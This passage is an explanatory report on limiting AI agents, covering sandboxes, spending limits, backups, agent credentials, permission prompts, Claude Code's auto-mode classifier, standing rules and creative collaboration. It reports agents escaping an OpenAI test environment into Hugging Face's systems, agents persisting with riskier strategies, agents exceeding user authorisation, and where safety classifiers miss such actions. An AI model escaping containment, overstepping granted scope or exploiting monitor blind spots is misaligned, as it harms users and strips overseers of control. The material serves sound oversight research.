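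A *sandbox* is an isolated computer, often a virtual one, that runs the agent's actions and limits their effects outside it. If the shop's agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the live site is unharmed. But an agent with no internet connection can't look up documentation or measure the live site's speed. Every connection the owner opens to allow this could also let data out. Feng and colleagues think a closed environment may be one of the few places where a level 5 agent is justified.

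Spending and time budgets limit the damage from an agent that keeps trying, like the one in the VIGIL tests that kept submitting jobs to expensive processors. A spending limit should apply to the total, since an agent with a limit of £20 per purchase can still make a hundred purchases. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes from a June meeting, reports that participants expected lawsuits over agents that run up large bills while legitimately pursuing a user's goal. They also discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. A strict limit would prevent that purchase. A strict time limit can be worse if it stops the agent halfway through updating a site and leaves the site broken.

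Separating test data from live data protects against an agent mistaking one database for the other. The owner of an online shop, for example, can give the agent a copy of the shop with invented customers and withhold the password to the real one. But a page that loads instantly with 50 invented customers may take four seconds with 100,000 real ones, so the agent could miss the slow page it was asked to fix. A full copy of the real data would make the timing realistic but also put customers' details in a second place.

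Drafts and staged changes let someone check an agent's work before it affects anyone. The agent writes an email without sending it, or edits a copy of a website that visitors can't see. Checking takes time, and the live site may change while the draft is waiting. Some faults also may not show up on the copy. For example, if stored pages keep showing an old price after it has changed, the owner won't see the problem unless someone changes a price on the copy.

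The last limit is a way to undo the agent's work, such as a backup or a saved earlier version of the site. It leaves the agent the most freedom, because the owner doesn't have to predict which changes will be bad. But if the last backup ran at midnight and the agent wipes the customer table at 3 p.m., restoring the backup loses 15 hours of orders. A backup also can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again.

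### Why reversibility matters more than the number of actions

In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 1,148 actions, or about one in 310, matched patterns for irreversible commands. These included deletions of whole folders, forced pushes (which can overwrite a project's shared history) and hard resets (which discard unsaved changes).

These few actions can account for most of the expected loss, which is

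$$\sum_i p_i c_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that action $i$ is a mistake and $c_i$ is the cost if it is. Suppose every action has a 1% chance of being a mistake, an ordinary mistake costs £2 to repair, and an irreversible one costs £5,000. Over 310 actions, the 309 ordinary ones contribute about £6 and the irreversible one contributes £50. Halving the number of ordinary mistakes would save about £3. Making a copy before the one dangerous command, so that a mistake there also costs £2 to repair, would save almost all of the £50.

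The costs are invented, and some of the 1,148 commands probably did no lasting harm, since deleting a folder of temporary files is routine. But a single action can be very expensive. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that Amazon's own AI coding tool caused at least two outages at its cloud business by making bad changes, including deleting an entire coding environment.

The form of an action is a poor guide to whether anyone can reverse it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, notes that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Commands are often easier to audit than clicks, but one command can do far more. The survey adds that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how much damage a mistake causes and how easily someone can undo it. An owner choosing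 between two tools for the same job should therefore usually prefer the one that keeps old versions.

### Permission that an outside service can check

The owner controls the shop's database but not the systems of other companies. If the agent tries to buy an image-compression service, the seller needs to know whether the owner agreed to the purchase, but a password shows only that the agent can get into the account.

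*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers, describes a credential that states what a person allows an agent to do, how much, and until when. Before acting, the service that receives the credential verifies the digital signature of whoever runs the agent and confirms that the permission is still valid and covers this exact action. It also applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or asking the person again before anything irreversible. After acting, it sends the person a receipt so that they can challenge the result. The signature identifies only the operator, and identifying the software would require an attestation.

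If the owner allows a set of actions $A$, a total of $m$ pounds and a deadline $T$, the permission covers an action $a$ costing $c$ at time $t$ only if

$$a \in A \;\land\; s + c \le m \;\land\; t < T \;\land\; \lnot\text{withdrawn},$$

where $s$ is what the agent has already spent. One seller can't calculate $s$ if the agent also shops elsewhere, so the owner's bank or card company is in a better position to enforce the total.

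Many agents will carry no such credential. An agent working in its owner's browser may send a service the same cookies and account details the owner would. Loosemore therefore advises services to limit important actions, and offer a way to undo those actions, whoever seems to be asking. This is probably the most useful advice in the briefing, because it doesn't depend on agents identifying themselves.

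Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys), sets out similar requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Every agent should have a verifiable identity, every transaction should have a defined scope, and every action should be linked to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority. Shikiar compares this with OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account and later withdraw it.

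Both writers have a stake in the subject. Loosemore is a founding partner of Public Digital, a consultancy that could gain work if organisations decide to prepare for agents. Shikiar's organisation, the FIDO Alliance, is writing the standards that the article calls for. The alliance says the chairs of its working groups include people from Google, OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard. Google also gave the alliance its payment protocol, AP2. Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that this will help to keep Google at the centre of the market. Loosemore is more cautious than Shikiar, and doesn't know whether methods designed for payments will work for benefits, health or housing.

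Payments are the furthest along, but even there use is limited. Shikiar cites Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa data showing purchases by agents moving from pilots to real deployment. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable heard a less hopeful account. Four major standards had appeared within a year. One, x402, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but its volumes had since fallen substantially, raising doubts about how much of the early demand was genuine. OpenAI had withdrawn an instant checkout pilot. According to the roundtable notes, there is also no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that isn't a legal person.

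The shared standards are unfinished. The FIDO Alliance announced its work on them in April, and its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes the payment specifications as still in development. EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has asked for feedback on a draft framework. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely tell each other what a consumer authorised an agent to do. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the wider problem of identifying agents as a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting. In Britain, four regulators wrote an open letter about personal agents in November, but Loosemore, in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position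 on agents using public services.

For now, the shop's owner can get much of the benefit from a payment card with a low limit and an early expiry date. The card limits how much the agent can spend and for how long, though it can't check what the agent buys.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think the owner shouldn't be able to remove these limits. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successive levels above that, it chooses between paths that a programmer wrote, picks tools and their settings, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

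"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews agent products and research and considers how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It argues that risk grows as people give up control, because errors cascade through later steps and operations that are safe separately can be harmful in combination. Letting agents write new code is particularly serious. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code available to agents and can, for example, block communication with third parties, but an agent that writes its own code could create a security breach they never foresaw. As a historical warning, the paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

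Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, and they support systems that keep some human control. But they conclude that full autonomy adds no clear benefit to weigh against its foreseeable harms. They argue from examples and likely mechanisms, and don't measure how often more autonomous agents cause harm.

The main objection is that limits waste capability. Mitchell and colleagues cite people who hope that highly autonomous AI could help with climate change and hunger or make up for human error, but reply that even very advanced AI should remain under some human control. Feng and colleagues raise the more practical objection that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Participants at Clifford Chance's roundtable worried that consumers who didn't understand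 what they were authorising would end up with standard, pre-set instructions that made agents much less useful.

This objection is stronger against frequent human intervention than against limits on access. An agent in a sandbox can work all night without consulting anyone. Exact limits can also block little useful work, as ContrAgent's small effect on permitted tasks suggests. But an owner who gives the agent read-only access because a good repair seemed unlikely to need more will lose that repair if it does need more.

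The disagreement also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include the shop's agent and most coding agents. The definition in their text is narrower, covering systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, the shop's agent isn't fully autonomous as long as it can't get out of its sandbox.

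### When a boundary fails

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the isolated environment in which the company was testing them. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated this environment. The incident weakens the idea that autonomy is simply a design choice, because an agent that gets past its limits is operating with more autonomy than its developer chose.

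OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that organisations should never assume any single control is fully robust, but that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. For each security goal, it recommends several overlapping, independent controls, some to prevent attacks, some to detect them and some to limit the damage. It also recommends continuously testing these controls with AI agents that try to break them, because harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap.

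Combined controls protect much better when their failures are independent. If three controls each fail in one attack out of ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in one attack out of a thousand. If all three rely on the same password, they could all fail together in one attack out of ten. Even the one-in-a-thousand figure understates the risk from an agent that can keep trying and learn from each attempt.

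Detection was also incomplete. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its commercial products to these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in July didn't know how significant those signs were. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

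The investigation also supports limits on time and effort. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

Stronger limits have delayed training. OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security, and in August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. This supports the objection that limits use up resources, but the company had to do much of the security work because the earlier limits failed.

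The shop's agent poses a much smaller risk, but the shop's owner can apply the same principle by having different companies enforce different limits. The database company can enforce the read-only password, the card company can enforce the spending limit, and a separate storage company can hold the backups in an account that the agent can't open. A mistake in the sandbox's settings might then expose the website's files but not the backups. The owner should test each limit before the work starts, for example by using the agent's password to try to delete a made-up customer record.

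## Approvals during the work: people, classifiers and standing rules

Even with limited access, the agent can still do things that the owner wants only sometimes. The shop's agent must be able to publish the site, but not every version should go live. Such cases need a decision just before the action runs. The scaffold can ask the owner, ask a second AI model, or apply a rule the owner wrote earlier. A person or a model can also consider what the owner meant, which a monitor with exact rules can't do.

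### Permission prompts

With a *permission prompt*, the scaffold pauses before running a command and shows it to the owner, who can allow it, refuse it, or turn off prompts for commands of that kind. After a refusal, the agent can try something else. The prompt protects owners only if they read the request, understand what the command would do, and know whether they want it.

Most prompts make the second condition hard to meet. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In that study, weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without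 asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users also avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything.

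Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. These figures are the developers' own estimates, though few people would overstate how careless they are.

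For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also want prompts to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Without that distinction, if the shop's owner refuses a command to delete duplicate customer records, the agent could reasonably conclude that only the command was wrong and merge the records with a script, even if the owner wanted the records left alone.

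### A classifier in the person's place

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that judges whether the user has authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. The scaffold immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that a narrow user rule permits.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can usually review and undo them.
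3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
5. If the model still objects, the scaffold blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the scaffold goes back to asking the user.

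The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own prose, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the results of tool calls, which can contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may not have the information needed to identify whose job it is.

The shop owner's request for a faster website doesn't permit deleting customer records, so the classifier should block the deletion. The classifier would probably never examine the code that stores finished product pages for an hour, because adding that code is an edit inside the project folder. Auto mode depends on dangerous actions reaching the classifier and on the user's messages showing what is allowed.

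Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's consent as covering more than it did. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push.

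### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

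| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the two made their mistakes independently, people would have refused about 16 (13.6%), so the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed seem to have been harder for people too. This calculation assumes that people still answer every prompt. People might do better if the scaffold asked them only about a few doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

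The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain this decline, but not why the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic tested its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so 13.6% probably understates how carefully people would treat a command aimed at their own live database. The study also compares the classifier with people clicking through prompts during other work, not with an expert who has time to examine each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

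The company's data from real use points the same way but is weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the overall rate of such harm would be slightly higher in auto mode, at about 7.2 sessions per 100,000 compared with 6.3.

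The programmer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries most about prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

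Anthropic was confident enough in the results to make auto mode the default on most plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan.

### When the request doesn't say what is allowed

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on requests with unclear boundaries. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear goal but an unclear permitted scope. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, partly because edits to project files, which skip the classifier, made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

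Seven months later, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the classifiers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't state this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approved the deletion. Across the three products, the classifiers approved 54–93% of out-of-scope actions.

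A stronger model didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the second stage called it, and the scaffold counts a refusal as a block. These refusals also caused many more permitted actions to be blocked.

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess at these rules. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could change, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again:

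| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Some of the remaining errors had other causes. In one run, Codex's classifier rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. A system that lets low risk make up for missing permission can override a limit the user has clearly stated.

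The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the classifiers. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, whereas 91 of the 384 original runs had ended with changes that the answer key forbade. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers also took the added sentences from the answer key, which made them always complete and correct, while an owner would have to think of them unaided. Still, "change only the product pages, and don't delete any records" takes a few seconds to write and would settle the question of the duplicate customer records.

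### Rules the user writes in advance

A user can also make such decisions permanent through *standing rules*, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action before the work starts. The scaffold then sorts each tool call into one or more of these kinds and applies the strictest matching rule. This depends on the scaffold sorting actions correctly and on the user being willing to decide in advance.

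*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this question with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

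| | Person decides every action | Model allows or asks | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than deciding on each action individually, and 14.5 points less than the model, after adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

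The rules were weak mostly because people used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. They were also more permissive than the other groups when prompted. For example, they approved 74% of requests to read private messages, while people who decided every action approved 35%. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt already protected.

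Participants had a good reason to choose "ask" for spending money, since a "never" rule would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride they wanted. That reason didn't apply to private information, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a designer relying on satisfaction ratings would have missed the difference in protection.

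The sentences that Yang and colleagues added worked much better than these rules, probably because they were narrower and made clear which actions were allowed. "Delete only files that belong to me" permits the useful deletions and forbids the others, whereas a rule that treats all deletions alike can't do both. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated answers and propose such a rule, for example allowing messages to one recipient but still asking about new ones. The user should have to confirm the rule because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, people may approve repeated requests only because they are tired.

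### Why people did well in one study and badly in the other

People who decided every action blocked about 60% of overreach in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants weren't simply refusing everything, since they let 94% of the necessary actions through. Several differences between the studies probably contributed:

- Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one. Length can't be the main reason, though, because the testers caught only about 17% even early on.
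- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command.
- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants regularly met something to refuse. Each of Anthropic's testers met one planted command among many ordinary ones.
- Supervising the assistant was the whole task in Yan's study. The testers were busy with a coding job, and the prompts interrupted it.

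The studies also measured different things. Nobody working on a real project would want the commands in Anthropic's test to run, but a traveller might want $12 insurance they hadn't asked for, so some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been sensible. Real coding work is closer to Anthropic's study in how many prompts people see and how few are dangerous, so Anthropic's result is a better guide to it. Yan's result suggests that people can do much better if they get a few clear requests, some of which they should refuse.

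The model did well in both studies. In Yan's study, it referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Auto mode would have blocked such actions and left the agent to find another way. Blocking everything Yan's model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

### Interruptions and questions

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed how people used Claude Code and was published in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked about each action by default. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from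 5% to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward active monitoring. That is plausible, but people who have turned off the prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so the interruption rate might rise even if they paid less attention. Few of the interruptions seem to be about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was because the agent was about to run a risky command.

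The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). These figures come from Claude's own classification of the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

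Questions like these can catch problems that a permission prompt would miss. The shop's owner is qualified to answer "How old may a displayed price be?" but not to judge a command that starts an hourly refresh. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

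### Approving the plan first

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan is short, comes before the user has lost any time, and describes choices in ordinary language. If the shop's agent wrote "store each product page and refresh it hourly", the owner could object before the agent had written any code. The difference in rejection rates shows that the same people who approve nearly every command will push back when they have something meaningful to judge. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans, because many users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach.

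*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that the coding agent Devin lets users approve a plan instead of each step. This assumes that the agent will follow the plan, which agents often fail to do. The experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) treats planning and execution as separate chances for a user to step in. Users can fix a bad plan when they review it, and can step in during execution if the agent carries out a good plan badly.

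A user who approves the plan and then checks only the final result may find that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, because each check takes time but waiting too long means redoing more work. If an agent makes a mistake ten minutes into an hour's work, a check at the end finds it 50 minutes later, while checks every 15 minutes would find it five minutes later. The researchers compared checks scheduled in this way with a single check at the end, using simulated tasks based on real agent failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item in a shopping cart. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred the checks along the way.

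### Watching the agent live

In theory, a person who watches an agent continuously can stop any mistake as it happens. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. The study compared people who used the sites themselves with people who watched an agent use them and could take over at any time.

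Supervised agents avoided more of the traps than people working alone. Their avoidance rate was higher for ten of the designs, the same for four and lower for two. The largest gain was on harmful default settings, from 33% to 80%. The groups were small, so the rates for individual designs are rough. The overall improvement came partly from people ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task kept them safe but left the work unfinished.

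People supervising the agent also noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than people working alone, because they followed the agent's choices and ignored the rest of the page. One participant who had accepted the agent's choice of trash bags later returned to the site and decided the bags were probably too small. The display showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as they did. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something.

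Few people would watch a coding agent this closely for hours. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly didn't, although their tasks were small enough that live monitoring was optional. Tang and colleagues' participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search settings, but wanted to make the decisions about money themselves. When the agent stopped and asked them to confirm something important, such as placing an order, they almost always checked what it had done before answering.

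## Creative partners in writing, art and music

A shop owner can eventually find out that an agent put the wrong price on a product page, because the price can be checked against the database. A novelist who asks an agent for a better ending has nothing to check it against, and an ending that every reader saw coming would be a failure. Trustworthiness still means doing what the collaborator relies on the agent to do, but the novelist relies on it partly for surprise. Researchers disagree about how much control the human should keep in such work.

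### The artistic case for unpredictability

*Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS* (Benford, Hazzard and colleagues, 2023) questions the rule that trustworthy autonomous systems (TAS) should be explainable, dependable, controllable and safe tools. Its argument is based on artworks in which people enjoyed the opposite qualities.

*Climb!*, by the composer and pianist Maria Kallionpää, is a duet for a concert pianist and a piano that can move its own keys. The score branches at certain difficult fragments, and the route it takes depends on whether the system registers the pianist's playing as correct. Three professional pianists who performed the work made some mistakes on purpose, because a performance without errors would have been dull and predictable. When the piano failed to play its own part, they had to improvise.

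The Broncomatic is a robotic rodeo bull designed to throw its rider. A chest strap estimates the rider's breathing, and the more the rider breathes, the more the bull twists and the more points the rider scores. Some riders most enjoyed holding their breath to keep the bull still when they knew they couldn't hold it much longer.

In *Sensitive Pictures*, at the Munch Museum in Oslo, visitors had a scripted phone call with a fictional Edvard Munch while software tried to read their emotions from their faces. They then received a postcard summarising the results. The software didn't explain its readings. The designers wanted visitors to interpret the results and work out for themselves what they had felt.

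These examples show that people can value error, loss of control and ambiguity. But each work is also reliable in some respects, so the examples don't show that people can do without dependability. The Broncomatic's rider wears safety equipment and lands on an inflatable floor, and an operator can shut the machine down. *Climb!* is built around mistakes but still needs its software to keep running. In one performance the system failed completely, and the pianist had to apologise to the audience.

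The riders and pianists had also agreed to take part, whereas the shop's customers had not agreed to an experiment with prices. Benford and colleagues accept much of this. They call for "responsible irresponsibility", in which people play freely inside a boundary that someone else made safe. They add that surrendering control presumes the larger system is safe, and that a forensic investigation or a liability dispute may need a real explanation.

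The boundary between contained and uncontained risk carries over to other work. A novelist can give an agent a copy of the manuscript and let it do anything to that copy, since a terrible chapter wastes only the time it takes to read. Once the book is on sale, a libellous sentence or a passage copied from another writer can do lasting harm.

### Sharing the initiative with an author

Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026), in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, take the opposing position that language models should be semi-autonomous partners that offer alternatives and criticism while a human author sets the direction and makes the decisions. Computer scientists call such systems *mixed-initiative* because the person and the program share in deciding what happens next.

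They argue that using an agent may weaken the author's skills, citing research in which people who had used a language model produced ideas that were less original even after they stopped using it. They also argue that creative goals often emerge during the work. An agent that completes a whole draft from a vague request has to guess at the goals, and the author may discover only at the end that it guessed wrong.

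Gallotta and colleagues also claim that predicting likely words limits a model's novelty in a way that can't be overcome. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents can already produce novel and surprising results, such as a new formula that GPT-5.2 derived in theoretical physics, though not yet ideas that transform a whole field. The advice to leave decisions to the author holds in either case, because even a very original agent can't look up an intention that the author is still forming. Models' weak results at choosing between research proposals are another reason to leave the final selection to a person.

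The two positions are closer than they look. The makers of MuseBots, programs that improvise music together, choose to accept whatever the programs play without editing it, and that choice is also an author's decision. The remaining disagreement is about which arrangement designers should encourage, and the answer is probably different for a live performance than for a novel.

### How one shared editor works

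Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built and tested an editor that divides the initiative in small steps:

1. The writer types as usual. The model suggests nothing until the writer presses a button.
2. The model reads the draft and proposes a continuation of at most one sentence, which appears at the cursor in grey.
3. The writer accepts the text up to the next punctuation mark with the Tab key, or ignores it and carries on typing.
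4. Accepted text turns black, like the rest of the draft, and the writer can edit it.
5. The editor logs each request, each acceptance or refusal, and the words it inserted.

The model suggests wording when the writer asks for it, and the writer decides what to keep. For half the participants, the editor also used a sample of their earlier writing to imitate their style.

In the experiment, 176 people each wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a writing coach. They rated how much each text felt like their own on a seven-point scale. Compared with the email, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Participants reported about 0.9 points less mental effort with AI. Raters judged the proposals slightly worse than the emails and found no clear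 difference between the cover letters and the emails.

Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, so some of the drop in ownership may be due to the task. People may feel closer to an email than to a proposal. The result for style is more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues assigned participants to the two groups at random. Imitating the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points and the model's share of the final text by about five percentage points, from roughly 30%.

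The writers who used more of the model's words felt more strongly that the text was theirs. That may make them more satisfied, but it also makes their sense of authorship a poor guide to who wrote what. Once accepted text turns black, only the log records which words came from the model.

Other designs affect ownership too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier work in which writers felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites a system that tracked where each piece of text came from. This information strengthened writers' sense of agency and ownership, apparently because it made them think about what the AI had contributed.

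### What comic authors handed over

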